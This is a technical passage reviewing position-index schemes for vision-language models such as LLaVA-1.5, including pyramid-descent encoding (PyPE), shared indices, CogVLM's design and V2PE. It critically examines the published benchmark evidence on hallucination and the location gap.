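The evidence for evenness is a set of maps showing how strongly information flows from each image token to the question's tokens. Zhao and colleagues averaged these maps over the 3,000 adversarial POPE questions for the raster, concentric and Manhattan models. In the raster model, the flow is dense only at the bottom right. They present the Manhattan map as more balanced and conclude that the model perceives the image better overall. Separate heatmaps for individual pictures show more attention to object details and other parts of the scene. They don't report a number for evenness, such as the variance across regions, for either kind of map.

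They also don't specify which layer the averaged maps come from. This matters because attention in Chen and colleagues' models concentrated on a few image tokens after the first layers, so a map could be even in the first layer and very uneven in later ones.

Balancing attention in every layer might not balance accuracy, because more attention to a region doesn't guarantee better answers about it. Jayakumar and Thilak measured the ordinary LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image on 3,000 questions and found that it was almost half a standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

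Zhao and colleagues did not measure accuracy by location, although two of them had helped create the pasted-object test. That test could also distinguish the Manhattan method from the concentric one. If distance matters, only the Manhattan model should lose accuracy as an object moves along the top edge from the middle to a corner.

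## Pyramid-descent position encoding

The concentric and Manhattan methods give each image token one index and keep it in every layer of the language model. Pyramid-descent visual position encoding (PyPE) changes the indices from layer to layer. It starts with the concentric rings and merges them from the centre outwards until the whole image shares a single index. Chen and colleagues, whose models were used in the matched comparison of raster and concentric order, published the method in July 2025.

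### Merging the rings

RoPE rotates the queries and keys anew in each layer, so each layer can use its own indices without any extra parameters. PyPE has one setting, the interval t, and works as follows:

1. Number the rings from the edge inwards, and set the largest allowed index to half the height of the grid, which is 12 for LLaVA-1.5.
2. At every layer whose number is a multiple of t, lower the largest allowed index by one, unless it is already 1.
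3. Give each token its ring number or the largest allowed index, whichever is smaller.
4. Rebuild the mask from the new indices.

In layer ℓ, a token in ring k has index min(k, P), where P = max(1, 12 − ⌊ℓ/t⌋) is the largest allowed index. On a 6 by 6 grid, the first step lowers P from 3 to 2, so the four central tokens get index 2, the same as the 12 tokens around them.

Chen and colleagues use t = 2 for their main results. The table shows the position indices of a 24 by 24 grid across the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. Layers are numbered from 1, and the text tokens continue the count from the largest image index.

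| Layers | Largest index | Central block with that index | Tokens in the block | Mean steps to the first text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 by 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 2–3 | 11 | 4 by 4 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 6–7 | 9 | 8 by 8 | 64 | 5.6 |
| 10–11 | 7 | 12 by 12 | 144 | 3.9 |
| 14–15 | 5 | 16 by 16 | 256 | 2.5 |
| 18–19 | 3 | 20 by 20 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 22–32 | 1 | 24 by 24 | 576 | 1.0 |

In the last 11 layers, every image token is one step from the first text token. A token on the border starts 12 steps away but averages 4.8 steps over all 32 layers. As in the concentric method, the centre is closer to the text than the border, but only in the earlier layers. This partly answers the objection that concentric order assumes everything important is in the middle.

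The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. Its loop starts one ring in from the edge, so the border keeps whatever value it was initialized with. If that value is 0, the border's index stays different from the rest, and the tokens never all share one index. The table follows the paper's text, in which all tokens share an index once P reaches 1.

PyPE's name refers to the Pyramid Vision Transformer, an image model that shrinks its grid of tokens from stage to stage. PyPE keeps all 576 tokens and makes only their indices coarser, so it saves no computation.

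The mask matters more here than in the concentric method because so many tokens share an index. The pseudocode specifies only that the mask follows from the indices. If tokens with the same index may all attend to one another, image tokens can exchange information in both directions throughout the last third of the model, as they do in the vision encoder. If raster order breaks the ties, those layers have the ordinary causal mask. These would be quite different remedies, and a gain from the first could have little to do with distance.

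### The case against anchor tokens

The growing block is meant to counter anchor tokens, the few image tokens where attention concentrates after the first layers. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that relies on these tokens underuses the detail in other patches and hallucinates plausible details instead. They cite OPERA, a 2024 method for reducing hallucination, whose developers found more hallucinations when the context contained more anchor tokens.

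That evidence may not carry over to images. In Zhao and colleagues' summary of the OPERA work, the tokens with persistently high attention were special text tokens, such as dashes and question marks. Zhao and colleagues also mention EAH, a study of image tokens, which found that a dense flow of information from image tokens in some attention heads can help reduce hallucination. Concentrated attention on a few patches could therefore be harmful or useful, depending on the patches and the heads.

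Chen and colleagues plotted the attention that each patch received in the first 16 layers. Both the concentric model and a control model with one index for the whole image had anchor tokens. The raster model did slightly better but favoured patches near the text. PyPE had fewer anchor tokens, gave each less attention, and spread its attention more continuously over the picture. Maps of all 32 layers for three pictures show the same difference. But the paper gives no count of anchor tokens over a large set of images, so the size and reliability of the effect are unknown.

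It is also unclear why PyPE would have this effect. Anchor tokens appear around the third layer, where the largest index has fallen only from 12 to 11, and only the four central image tokens have different indices from those in the concentric scheme. Any large difference in attention there must come from what the model learned in training or from ordinary variation between runs. A shared index does not prevent anchor tokens either, since they also appeared in the control model that used one index in every layer.

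Even a reliable drop in anchor tokens wouldn't show that the model uses the image better. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) examines how strongly image regions support LLaVA-1.5's choice between yes and no on adversarial POPE questions. Correct answers depended much more on the region relevant to the question, while some hallucinations followed a misleading region. One could test PyPE similarly by suppressing the anchor tokens in the raster model and checking whether its answers improve.

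There is little evidence on captions. For the parody portrait of a dog, PyPE's caption avoids mentioning a dining table, unlike the raster model's, but it describes "a woman, possibly a nun, with a dog's face". For a photograph of a handwritten sign, PyPE reproduces the joke website's wording, while the raster and concentric models describe it as a foreign language. These examples suggest that the model can pick up more detail, but they can't show that it hallucinates less often. Chen and colleagues don't report scores on CHAIR, the measure on which the concentric and Manhattan methods had their most credible gains.

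### Results against raster order

The comparison with raster order uses the same three model sizes, training data and settings as the concentric one.

| Test | 7B raster | 7B PyPE | Change at 7B | Change at 3B | Change at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception (maximum 2,000) | 1510.72 | 1542.19 | +31.47 | +12.36 | +47.96 |
| MME commonsense reasoning (maximum 200) | 135.71 | 130.00 | −5.71 | −5.71 | −1.43 |
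| MMBench, English | 64.97 | 66.65 | +1.68 | +0.45 | +1.49 |
| MMStar | 35.25 | 36.51 | +1.26 | +1.52 | +1.90 |
| GQA | 62.12 | 62.71 | +0.59 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| VizWiz | 50.34 | 53.11 | +2.77 | +10.15 | +4.31 |
| TextVQA | 46.16 | 46.73 | +0.57 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| OK-VQA | 54.32 | 54.96 | +0.64 | +0.77 | −1.72 |
| POPE, random | 88.33 | 88.27 | −0.06 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| POPE, popular | 87.13 | 87.43 | +0.30 | +0.77 | −0.73 |
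| POPE, adversarial | 85.63 | 85.67 | +0.04 | +0.13 | −0.43 |

The gains are small but unusually consistent. PyPE beats raster order on all 15 scores for question answering and general ability at 7 billion parameters, and on 12 of the 15 at each of the other sizes. Concentric order beat raster order far less often at the two larger sizes. Models with PyPE also read text slightly better than the raster model at every size, while the concentric models did slightly worse.

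Still, 39 wins out of 45 are weaker evidence than 39 independent wins would be, because the 15 scores at each size come from the same pair of models. One lucky training run can raise many of them together. Plain concentric rings also produce 60 to 80 percent of the VizWiz gain, so the merging can't account for most of it.

The 7-billion-parameter baseline may be the public LLaVA-1.5 model rather than a new training run. Its MME perception score of 1510.72 matches the 1510.7 that Liu and colleagues published for that model, and two separate training runs would rarely agree so closely. If it is the public model, the comparison is still far better than one with a sampled baseline, because the data and the recipe are the same, but differences in software or hardware could contribute to a gain of a point or so.

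On MME, 25 of the 31 points gained at 7 billion parameters come from the existence, count, position and colour subtasks, with position contributing 18. The position score also rises by 5 points at 3 billion parameters and by 18 at 13 billion. It would be surprising if pyramid-descent indices improved a model's sense of position, because they can't distinguish left from right. The subtask is also so small that 18 points amount to about five answers. The only MME reasoning score that the paper reports falls at all three model sizes.

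There is no sign on POPE that PyPE reduces hallucination. At 7 billion parameters, the model with PyPE gives 2 fewer correct answers out of 3,000 on the random version, 9 more on the popular version and 1 more on the adversarial version. At 13 billion, it gives 22, 22 and 13 fewer. PyPE's average at 7 billion, 87.1, is slightly higher than the Manhattan model's, but it is only 0.1 points above its own raster baseline, which is much stronger than the Manhattan model's baseline.

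PyPE's clearest loss is on OK-VQA at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy falls from 57.38 with raster order to 55.66. This drop contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that all three PyPE models consistently match or beat the baselines. The larger model has 40 layers, so t = 2 leaves nearly half of them with a single index, which may be too many. With t = 4, the same model scores 57.42, about the same as with raster order.

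### How much depends on the interval

Chen and colleagues also trained models with intervals of 1, 3 and 4. The table gives their MME perception scores.

| Size | Raster | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1488.30 | 1479.53 | 1500.66 | 1470.45 | 1466.70 |
| 7B | 1510.72 | 1507.19 | 1542.19 | 1503.95 | 1497.18 |
| 13B | 1581.45 | 1608.01 | 1629.41 | 1583.84 | 1607.63 |

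At 3 and 7 billion parameters, PyPE beats raster order only with t = 2. The four PyPE models at 7 billion average 1512.6, just 2 points above the raster model. The study also covers OK-VQA, TextVQA and MMStar, for a total of 12 combinations of model size and benchmark. PyPE beats raster order in 11 of the 12 with t = 2, but in only 13 of 36 cases with the other three intervals.

Such a narrow optimum is hard to explain, because changing the interval t moves the method gradually between two simpler ones. A very long interval leaves the concentric rings unchanged, and a very short one gives the whole image a single index almost from the start. In a 32-layer model, t = 1 gives all image tokens the same index by layer 11, while t = 4 never lowers the largest index below 4. On OK-VQA, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 50.53, 55.66, 54.90 and 57.42 for t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, a less smooth change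 than one would expect.

Setting t = 1 may do worse because it merges the indices too early. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses simple classifiers to predict a patch's row and column from its vector at each layer. In LLaVA-7B, the classifiers did poorly where the tokens entered the language model, much better over the next layers, and best around layer 12. By then, t = 1 has merged all the indices, while t = 2 still leaves six distinct ones. If the model needs different indices to work out where patches are, merging them early could hurt, and merging them later could be harmless because the tokens' content already carries the positions. But this doesn't explain why t = 3 and t = 4, which merge even later, do worse than t = 2.

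*Cross-Layer Vision Smoothing* (2025) uses nearly the opposite schedule. It gives all image tokens the same index in the first layer only, on the grounds that the model has not yet processed the image and should start without a bias. PyPE keeps the indices most distinct in that layer. Training a PyPE model with the schedule reversed would help show whether the direction matters.

The choice of t = 2 also inflates the main results, since Chen and colleagues compared the intervals on four of the benchmarks they then used to compare PyPE with raster order. If four equally good methods each get one run, the best score will on average lie about one standard deviation above the true mean. But chance doesn't easily explain why the same interval came first on MME perception at all three sizes, which would happen only once in 16 times if all four were equally good.

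Repeated training runs would settle this, but the PyPE paper reports no error bars. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026), which compares nine position encodings for small image classifiers, shows how a single run can mislead. With one random seed, an ordinary learned encoding beat the proposed one on satellite images by 94.67 to 94.12 percent, but over three seeds the proposed encoding had the highest average of all nine. Many of PyPE's gains are no larger than that half-point gap. Three runs each for raster order and PyPE at 7 billion parameters would be a reasonable minimum.

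### Grounding scored by description

Chen and colleagues report that PyPE significantly improves object localization on the RefCOCO datasets. However, as in the concentric comparison, they use CIDEr, which measures the quality of descriptions rather than the accuracy of bounding boxes.

| Dataset and split | 7B raster | 7B PyPE | Change at 7B | Change at 3B | Change at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
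| RefCOCO, validation | 34.19 | 35.16 | +0.97 | −0.52 | +0.95 |
| RefCOCO, test A | 18.07 | 16.51 | −1.56 | +0.25 | +2.53 |
| RefCOCO, test B | 46.89 | 48.04 | +1.15 | +0.84 | +1.87 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 34.30 | 34.17 | −0.13 | +0.58 | +1.02 |
| RefCOCO+, test A | 21.63 | 21.22 | −0.41 | +0.75 | +3.37 |
| RefCOCO+, test B | 43.53 | 41.46 | −2.07 | +1.42 | +1.14 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | 61.21 | 64.62 | +3.41 | +2.86 | −0.50 |
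| RefCOCOg, test | 59.40 | 64.13 | +4.73 | +2.81 | +1.63 |

At 7 billion parameters, scores improve on four splits and get worse on four. At each of the other two sizes, they improve on seven of the eight. PyPE therefore seems to avoid most of the losses that concentric order had on this test, and models may describe objects slightly better with it than with raster order.

The largest gains at the two smaller sizes are on RefCOCOg, whose phrases are more than twice as long as those in RefCOCO. A model that began writing slightly longer or more detailed descriptions would match those longer phrases better, even if it located objects no more accurately. The same change could lower its score on RefCOCO+, where the phrases are short, and the 7-billion-parameter model did lose points on all three RefCOCO+ splits. Measuring the average length of the descriptions would help test this explanation.

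Box accuracy can also change when the choice of object hardly does. In a 2026 study of box refinement, Ma notes that models can pick the right object and still draw an imprecise box. On 31,921 phrases, a second look at the chosen region raised the share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 from 88.5 to 89.7 percent, and the share with at least 0.9 from 55.8 to 61.1 percent. A score for descriptions would miss such a gain in precision, or a loss, so the CIDEr results don't show whether PyPE makes boxes better or worse.

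### Later work

No independent group seems to have retrained PyPE, and later papers on position indices tend to omit it from their comparisons. *OMEGA* (2025) tests four alternatives to the usual two-dimensional indices, none of which is PyPE. In *C^2ROPE* (2026), Ye, Zhao and colleagues extend the idea of a centre-based mask to models of three-dimensional scenes, and name the concentric and Manhattan methods as predecessors. Their method keeps each token's raster index and adds its horizontal and vertical distance from the centre, so tokens on opposite sides of the image remain distinct. Chen and colleagues list extending PyPE to video as future work.

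The main criticism comes from *DAPE-BR* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which objects to the rings that PyPE starts with because patches on opposite sides of a ring share an index while neighbours in adjacent rings do not, and because the crowded outer rings dominate. PyPE removes the second problem as the rings merge, but even more patches then share an index. PyPE also departs from *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models*, which recommends an unambiguous layout of positions.

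PyPE changes the distances among image tokens together with the distances from image to text. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these two changes for models with two-dimensional indices, and the same approach would suit PyPE. One variant could merge the indices only when text attends to the image, and another could merge them only when image tokens attend to one another.

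PyPE's effect on the location gap is also unmeasured, but the trained 7-billion-parameter model can be downloaded from Sakura927's *PyPE-LLaVA-7B* page on Hugging Face. Running Xing and colleagues' pasted-object test on it would show whether objects at the border are still harder to recognize than those in the centre. PyPE should leave much the same gap as the concentric method if distance in the early layers matters most, and a smaller one if the later layers matter more.

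## One position index for the whole image

In the last third of its layers, the 7-billion-parameter PyPE model gives all image tokens the same index. A simpler remedy does this in every layer. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, all 576 image tokens could have index 1, with the text continuing from 2. Each text token would then be equally far from every patch, so the fiftieth would be 50 steps from all of them. If long-term decay causes the location gap, a shared index should remove it, whereas the other remedies only move it or make it smaller.

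RoPE then rotates every patch's key by the same amount relative to a given text token, so it cannot favour one patch over another. Attention to the whole image can still weaken as an answer gets longer, but it weakens equally for all patches.

### The layout information that remains

A shared index contains no information about layout, whereas raster indices give the order of the patches and ring indices separate the edge from the centre. With a shared index, the language model can get a patch's location only from the vision encoder's features and, in some versions, from the causal mask.

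The mask can reveal order without any position numbers. Suppose each image token divides its attention evenly among the image tokens it can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gets all of its new content from itself. The 24th token gets 1/24 of its new content from the first token, and the last token gets 1/576. The first token's share falls along the sequence, so later layers could learn to estimate a token's position from it.

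If the mask instead lets all image tokens attend to one another, this clue disappears. The language model then treats the image as an unordered set, so shuffling the tokens after the encoder would not change the answer. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which presents a small cybersecurity model, describes a similar case. Some of the model's layers use no position encoding, and the paper calls the image tokens in those layers permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the inputs only shuffles the outputs. With a causal mask this isn't strictly true, for the reason above. The paper does not establish whether removing the order helps or hurts.

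The encoder's features may be enough to answer many questions. The Qwen2.5-VL models that Cui and colleagues tested relied almost entirely on the encoder to tell left from right, and shuffling LLaVA-1.5's image tokens lowered its POPE score by only 0.2 points.

Grounding may depend more on the index. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of numbering the image tokens that remain after pruning discards most of them to save computation. One keeps the original indices, with gaps, and the other renumbers the remaining tokens consecutively. The original indices work better on RefCOCO, which tests finding objects, while consecutive ones work better on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. In LLaVA-1.5 with 64 image tokens left, consecutive numbering also raises attention from the text to the image. Bringing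 image tokens closer to the text may therefore help a model read, while losing their original positions hurts its ability to find objects. However, these results concern pruned images, and a model trained throughout with a shared index might learn to work without the original positions.

### Early models with a shared index

The shared index predates most of the other remedies. In *CogVLM*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) gave all image tokens the same index because the encoder had already supplied position information. They also wanted to keep sequences short and to stop questions from focusing on the lower part of the image, which is nearest to the text in raster order. Xing and colleagues made the same long-term decay argument a year later.

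CogVLM draws accurate boxes with a shared index. Its grounding version scored 92.76 percent on the RefCOCO validation set, compared with 89.36 for Qwen-VL, and it beat Qwen-VL on all eight RefCOCO splits. These scores measure box accuracy, unlike the CIDEr scores in the concentric and PyPE comparisons. But CogVLM has a much larger vision encoder than LLaVA-1.5 and separate language-model weights for image tokens, and its pretraining included grounding data for 40 million images. Without a raster-index version for comparison, it is unclear whether the shared index helped.

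Wang and colleagues tested the mask separately, which is rare in this area. They kept the shared index and compared the causal mask with a full mask that lets all image tokens attend to one another.

| Benchmark | Causal mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 142.8 | 141.0 |
| NoCaps captions (CIDEr) | 120.1 | 117.2 |
| OK-VQA | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| TextVQA | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| VQAv2 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

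The causal mask did better on all five. Wang and colleagues found this slightly counterintuitive, since a full mask gives each token access to more information, and suggest that the causal mask better fits a language model's structure. The full mask may also do worse because it removes the language model's only remaining information about token order. The differences are small, though, and come from short training runs of 6,000 steps.

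*mPLUG-Owl3* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared index mainly to handle several images at once. The model keeps image tokens out of the text sequence and puts a placeholder where each image belongs. In four of the language model's layers, text tokens attend directly to the image tokens, and all patches of an image use the index of its placeholder. The index therefore shows the order of the images and where each one appeared in the text, but it doesn't distinguish patches within an image. The mask provides no layout information either, because image tokens don't attend to one another in the language model.

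The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 82.1 on VQAv2 and 65.0 on GQA, both the highest among the compared models of its size, and 69.0 on TextVQA, just below the best score of 70.4. As with CogVLM, the models differ in too many other ways for these scores to show that the index helped.

### Four ways to number the same image

*MouSi* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison, between LLaVA-1.5-style models trained with a shared index, with one index per row, and with one index per row plus a learned vector for each column.

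| Numbering | Average of nine benchmarks | POPE | MMBench | TextVQA | SEED-Bench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each token | 63.4 | 85.9 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 66.2 |
| One index for the whole image | 64.2 | 86.3 | 67.4 | 58.4 | 65.7 |
| One index per row | 56.7 | 86.1 | 46.4 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| One index per row, plus column vectors | 64.0 | 86.3 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 66.2 |

The shared index raises the average by 0.8 points, and nearly half of the total gain comes from MMBench. The first-row scores are probably from the public LLaVA-1.5 model, since they match its published scores on all six benchmarks for which Wang and colleagues list them. Differences in training or evaluation software could therefore explain part of the gain. A cautious reading is that numbering every token separately helps little or not at all on these benchmarks.

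The large loss with one index per row is harder to explain. Fan and colleagues suggest that sharing by row corrupts the encoder's own position information. But using one index for the whole image groups even more tokens together without causing this harm, and concentric rings don't cause it either. The training run may also have gone wrong. The model with one index per row loses 18 points on MMBench and 10.6 on SEED-Bench, yet scores slightly higher than the baseline on POPE. A stable POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a new numbering has left a model's general ability intact.

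The same paper also contains an indirect test of distance. Some of its models use two vision encoders, whose tokens enter the language model one after the other. Fan and colleagues swapped the order in two of these models. Across 18 comparisons, scores were higher with CLIP, the strongest encoder, closer to the text in nine and further away in seven, with two ties. These results barely support their conclusion that CLIP works better when its tokens are closer to the text.

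### The All-One control

Chen and colleagues trained models with a shared index, called All-One, as a control for PyPE. They used the same data and settings as for their raster models.

All-One probably changes the mask as well as the indices. Chen and colleagues illustrate a separate mask for each numbering and generate PyPE's masks from its index matrix. If a token may attend to every image token whose index is no higher than its own, then giving all 576 image tokens the same index lets them all attend to one another. Chen and colleagues don't state this outright, but if it is true, All-One also removes the order that the causal mask would have preserved, and the CogVLM experiment suggests that the full mask alone could slightly reduce accuracy.

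| Test | 7B raster | 7B All-One | Change at 7B | Change at 3B | Change at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1510.72 | 1474.13 | −36.59 | +1.16 | +26.67 |
| MME position subtask | 128.33 | 141.67 | +13.34 | 0.00 | +11.67 |
| POPE, random | 88.33 | 87.30 | −1.03 | +0.03 | −0.84 |
| POPE, popular | 87.13 | 86.57 | −0.56 | +0.47 | −0.57 |
| POPE, adversarial | 85.63 | 85.53 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.13 |
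| VizWiz | 50.34 | 55.32 | +4.98 | +8.20 | +2.62 |
| OK-VQA | 54.32 | 52.50 | −1.82 | +0.63 | −5.98 |
| TextVQA | 46.16 | 45.98 | −0.18 | +0.06 | −0.41 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.80 | 54.77 | −0.03 | −0.40 | −1.31 |

On MME, the 7-billion-parameter model loses nearly 37 points overall but gains 8 on the four subtasks that papers on hallucination usually report. The other six perception subtasks, which include recognizing landmarks and artworks, therefore lose 45 points in total. Chen and colleagues conclude that a shared index is good enough for coarse perception but too crude for fine detail. The results at other sizes only partly support this, since the six subtasks lose 14 points at 3 billion parameters and none at 13 billion.

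The position score rises for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters even though the index no longer contains position information. The gain at 7 billion makes it unlikely that the model depends on distinct indices for this kind of question. But that gain could come from as few as four answers, so it doesn't show that the model has become better at locating objects.

All-One does not reduce hallucination on POPE. At 7 billion parameters, it gives 31 fewer correct answers out of 3,000 on the random version, 17 fewer on the popular version and 3 fewer on the adversarial one. Across the 15 scores for question answering and general ability, All-One beats raster order on seven and trails on eight at 7 billion parameters. At 13 billion, it leads on five, trails on nine and ties on one. Its 6-point loss on OK-VQA at that size is larger than the loss with concentric order or PyPE.

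All-One and concentric order both raise VizWiz scores, but a preference for the centre of the image can't be the main reason. Concentric order favours the centre and All-One doesn't, yet All-One's gain at 7 billion parameters is more than twice as large. Bringing the whole image closer to the text might help, or the new models might just answer "unanswerable" more often.

Descriptions of marked objects mostly get worse. The table shows the change in CIDEr score from raster order to All-One.

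| Dataset and split | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | −2.72 | −1.20 | −0.02 |
| RefCOCO, test A (people) | −0.53 | −1.61 | −0.23 |
| RefCOCO, test B (other objects) | −5.18 | −5.63 | −0.85 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | −0.64 | −1.02 | +0.98 |
| RefCOCO+, test A (people) | −0.27 | −0.90 | +0.34 |
| RefCOCO+, test B (other objects) | −2.49 | −3.70 | −1.87 |
| RefCOCOg, validation | −2.05 | +1.86 | −2.08 |
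| RefCOCOg, test | −1.70 | +2.50 | −1.21 |

Scores fall in 20 of the 24 comparisons. At every size, the largest losses within RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are on test B, as they were for the 7-billion-parameter concentric model. All-One's losses on test B weaken the idea that the concentric model did badly there because the objects are further from the centre. Both methods give many patches the same index, which may make it harder for the model to match a marked region to the right patches. CogVLM's box scores suggest that enough grounding data can overcome this. Its RefCOCO test B score is 3.8 points below its validation score, about the same as Qwen-VL's gap of 4.0 points.

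Missing layout information might cause errors like those in one caption of the parody portrait. The portrait shows a woman with a dog's face, but the All-One model describes a woman with a brown dog sitting next to her and adds a boat in the background. A single caption can't show how common such errors are.

### Balanced Position Assignment on the nine-cell probe

All-One models use a shared index throughout training, whereas Balanced Position Assignment changes the indices of models that are already trained. The first version of Zhu, Bai and colleagues' paper on the nine-cell probe, from September 2025, reported that Balanced Position Assignment produced large gains on the probe without retraining. They dropped the method from the revised version, *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2026).

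The table compares the models before and after the change. The variances are calculated by dividing by 8, as in the first version, so they are slightly higher than those given earlier for the same models. The last column is an estimate of how much variance would remain if the only change were in how readily the model answered yes.

| Model | Average accuracy before | After | Variance before | After | Expected from a change in yes answers alone |
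|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 64.95 | 96.41 | 54.90 | 0.02 | about 2.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 70.82 | 93.78 | 16.79 | 9.97 (probably 0.58) | about 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.0 | 92.08 | 8.75 | 1.49 | about 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.49 | 81.28 | 1.74 | 2.06 | about 1.9 |

The nine accuracies printed in the LLaVA-v1.6 row average 92.67, not the stated 93.78, although they do match the stated variance of 9.97. One cell is 84.47, while the other eight average 93.7. If that cell should be 94.47, the average becomes exactly 93.78 and the variance falls to about 0.58. Most likely, a digit was misprinted and the variance was calculated from the misprinted value. The method would then have made LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy much more even across the image than the printed variance implies.

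### Better matching or more yes answers

The correct answer on this probe is always yes, so LLaVA-NeXT's entire rise in accuracy, from 65 to 96 percent, could in principle come from a greater tendency to answer yes.

The last column estimates what the variance would be if only the threshold for saying yes had changed. The estimates use the earlier bell-curve model, with the same spread of evidence in every cell, and shift the threshold by the same amount in all nine cells until the average matches the reported one. For LLaVA-NeXT, a lower threshold alone would reduce the variance from 54.90 to about 2.2, which is 96 percent of the reported fall. It would account for about 80 percent of the fall for Gemma 3 and about 90 percent for LLaVA-v1.6, with the misprint corrected.

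The remaining variance in these three models is lower than the estimates, so a uniform change of threshold doesn't explain everything. The shared index may have made the evidence more even. But a model that had largely stopped using the picture might also produce LLaVA-NeXT's variance of 0.02. Every cell of the probe uses the same 10,000 captions, so a model that judged only whether a caption sounded plausible would accept the same captions in all nine cells and have zero variance.

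Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only one of the four models that does not answer yes more often with a shared index, and the only one whose accuracy does not become more even across the image. It normally uses separate height and width indices, but giving all its image tokens the same index without retraining lowers its average accuracy by only 1.2 points. The model therefore hardly needs those indices to decide whether one of nine pictures fits a caption.

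Without questions whose right answer is no, the probe doesn't establish that a shared index closes the location gap.

### Results after further training

For other benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues adapted the models to the shared index by fine-tuning small LoRA matrices on 10,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. They made two passes through the examples for Gemma 3 and one each for LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They also trained a LLaVA-1.5 model with a shared index from scratch, using the same two stages as Xing and colleagues.

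| Model | Benchmark | Baseline | Shared index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | HallusionBench | 63.93 | 60.15 |
| Gemma 3 | CRPE | 70.02 | 68.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScienceQA | 78.98 | 89.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5, from scratch | MMMU-Pro, four options | 35.22 | 34.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5, from scratch | HallusionBench | 48.25 | 52.05 |

The 10-point gain on ScienceQA depends on a baseline that later changed. The revised paper gives 88.60 for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same benchmark, and against that figure the gain is half a point.

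The fine-tuned models also lack a proper control, because the baselines were not fine-tuned. Even a few hundred training steps can teach a model to answer in the format a benchmark expects, which would raise its score whichever indices it used. Fine-tuning might also have lowered Gemma 3's scores, regardless of the shared index, because the training examples were made for LLaVA-1.5, an older model. Fine-tuning each model on the same 10,000 examples with its original indices would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the shared index.

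The LLaVA-1.5 comparison avoids part of this problem because both models were fully trained. The shared index lowers the MMMU-Pro score by 0.8 points, or about 14 of the 1,730 questions, and raises the HallusionBench score by 3.8 points. It scores higher on both benchmarks than the concentric model, which scored 33.40 and 49.21. But Gemma 3 loses almost exactly as much on HallusionBench as LLaVA-1.5 gains. HallusionBench also uses yes-or-no questions, so a change in how often a model says yes could move its score in either direction.

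On the four MME subtasks, the same LLaVA-1.5 model scores 648.33, slightly below the 651.66 of Chen and colleagues' raster model, a properly trained baseline. The All-One model, which has the same architecture and also uses a shared index, scores above that baseline, at 660.00.

### A different cause in the revised paper

In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues attributed the uneven accuracy to the position indices, so they gave all image tokens the same index. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute it to the causal mask and replace the shared index with a method that adds an average of all image tokens to each token. They compare the new method with concentric causal attention, but not with the shared index.

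The new explanation is hard to reconcile with the old result for LLaVA-NeXT. Giving all image tokens the same index does not by itself change the mask, so if the mask causes most of the unevenness, much of the unevenness should have remained. Instead, the variance fell almost to zero. Either the mask is not the main cause in that model, or the variance fell mostly because the model answered yes more often.

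## Compressed and inherited position indices

Each image token raises the position index by 1 in raster order, by 0 with a shared index, and by a fraction in between with variable visual position encoding (V2PE). ID-Align, a method for models that read an image at two resolutions, gives the high-resolution tokens the same indices as the low-resolution ones. Both methods were developed to handle long inputs and large images, and neither was tested for a location gap. But they could affect the gap indirectly, because both bring the far corner of an image closer to the text in position index.

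### Steps smaller than one

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *V2PE*, argue that image tokens need less distance between them than words do because neighbouring image tokens resemble each other more. Their rule adds 1 to the index for each text token and an equal or smaller step for each image token. The possible steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. During training, the step varies between images but stays constant within an image, so the model learns to work with all nine. Users can then choose a step that suits the length of their input. RoPE can handle fractional indices without modification because it only multiplies them by an angle.

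For example, suppose the 576 tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image are numbered in steps of 1/16, and the text before the image ends at index 0. The first image token has index 1/16, the last token in the first row has 1.5, and the last token in the image has 36. The image therefore spans 36 positions instead of 576, and the question starts at index 37.

| Step | Positions spanned by the image | Top-left token to the text | Between vertical neighbours | Fastest rotation between horizontal neighbours |
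|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 576 | 24 | 57° |
| 1/4 | 144 | 144.8 | 6 | 14° |
| 1/16 | 36 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 3.6° |
| 1/256 | 2.25 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.2° |

V2PE keeps the token order and the causal mask, and the top-left token is still furthest from the text. The nearest token is at a distance of 1, where the idealized query and key from the concentric example keep 97 percent of their score. With a step of 1/16, the furthest token is at a distance of 36.9, where they keep 55 percent. With a step of 1/256, it is at 3.2, where they keep 80 percent. The difference between the nearest and furthest tokens therefore falls from 74 percentage points to 42 at a step of 1/16, and to 17 at 1/256. If distance causes the location gap, only the smallest steps should come close to removing it.

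### Results on long inputs

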